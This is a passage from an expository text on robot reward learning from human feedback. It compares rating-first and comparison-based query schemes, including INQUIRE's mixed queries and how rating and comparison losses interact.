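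Callaghan, who also worked on INQUIRE, later studied how the form of the reward function affects which questions the robot asks. One form contained only weights, as in the spoon example. Another also contained a preferred value for each feature, so it could represent a person who wants the spoon a certain distance from the pan and doesn't care about moving it any farther. In simulation, the robot learned best when its reward function had the same form as the teacher's. It also tended to ask for a wider variety of feedback when it had preferred values to learn. An in-person study produced largely similar results.

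### Ratings first, comparisons later

Rating early and comparing later, as White and colleagues suggest, could reduce the number of clips a person has to watch. Suppose a person wants to find the best of 20 trajectories, makes no mistakes, and watches both trajectories afresh for every comparison. Rating them into classes of seven, seven and six takes 20 viewings. If the top class has six trajectories, finding the best one takes five comparisons, or 10 more viewings, for a total of 30. With comparisons alone, the person needs 19 comparisons, or 38 viewings.

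The saving in time is smaller. At the average speeds of White and colleagues' participants, the staged method would take about 120 seconds and comparisons alone about 131. Unlike comparisons alone, the staged method can also drop the best trajectory before the second stage, if the person carelessly rates it neutral. But its ratings show whether the winner is any good, if the robot keeps them.

Metz and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that ratings are the better way to start. When they reduced the number of answers, comparisons still worked relatively well, but ratings became noticeably less effective. The test was slightly artificial because they had set the rating bins using the full dataset. Early ratings also carry less information when nearly everything the robot does is bad.

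INQUIRE's robot could mix good-or-bad ratings with comparisons. When it took query costs into account, it asked for ratings mainly at the start in one domain, mainly in the middle in another, and throughout the spacecraft task. This suggests that no single order is best for every task, even with a teacher who never makes mistakes.

A better argument for saving comparisons until later is that the robot can tailor them to what it has already learned. Mehta and Losey collected demonstrations before preferences because earlier researchers had proved that it is best to start with feedback the robot can't tailor. Comparisons benefit most from tailoring, because a robot with a rough idea of the reward can pick two trajectories that separate the remaining possibilities. Ratings of whatever the robot happens to do could provide that rough idea. Late in a session, drifting standards would also affect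 comparisons less than ratings, since the person judges both trajectories at the same time.

A designer who combines ratings and comparisons also has to check that the two losses are compatible. White and colleagues' boundary-based loss pulls the returns of neutral trajectories towards the middle of the neutral interval. If the person then says that one neutral trajectory is better than another, the comparison loss pushes their returns apart while the rating loss pulls them back together. Kharyal and colleagues' R4 avoids this conflict because it lets comparisons determine the order within a class. But comparisons can stretch the gaps between returns until R4's soft ranks stop providing a gradient, so the designer would still need to adjust the smoothing parameter ε.
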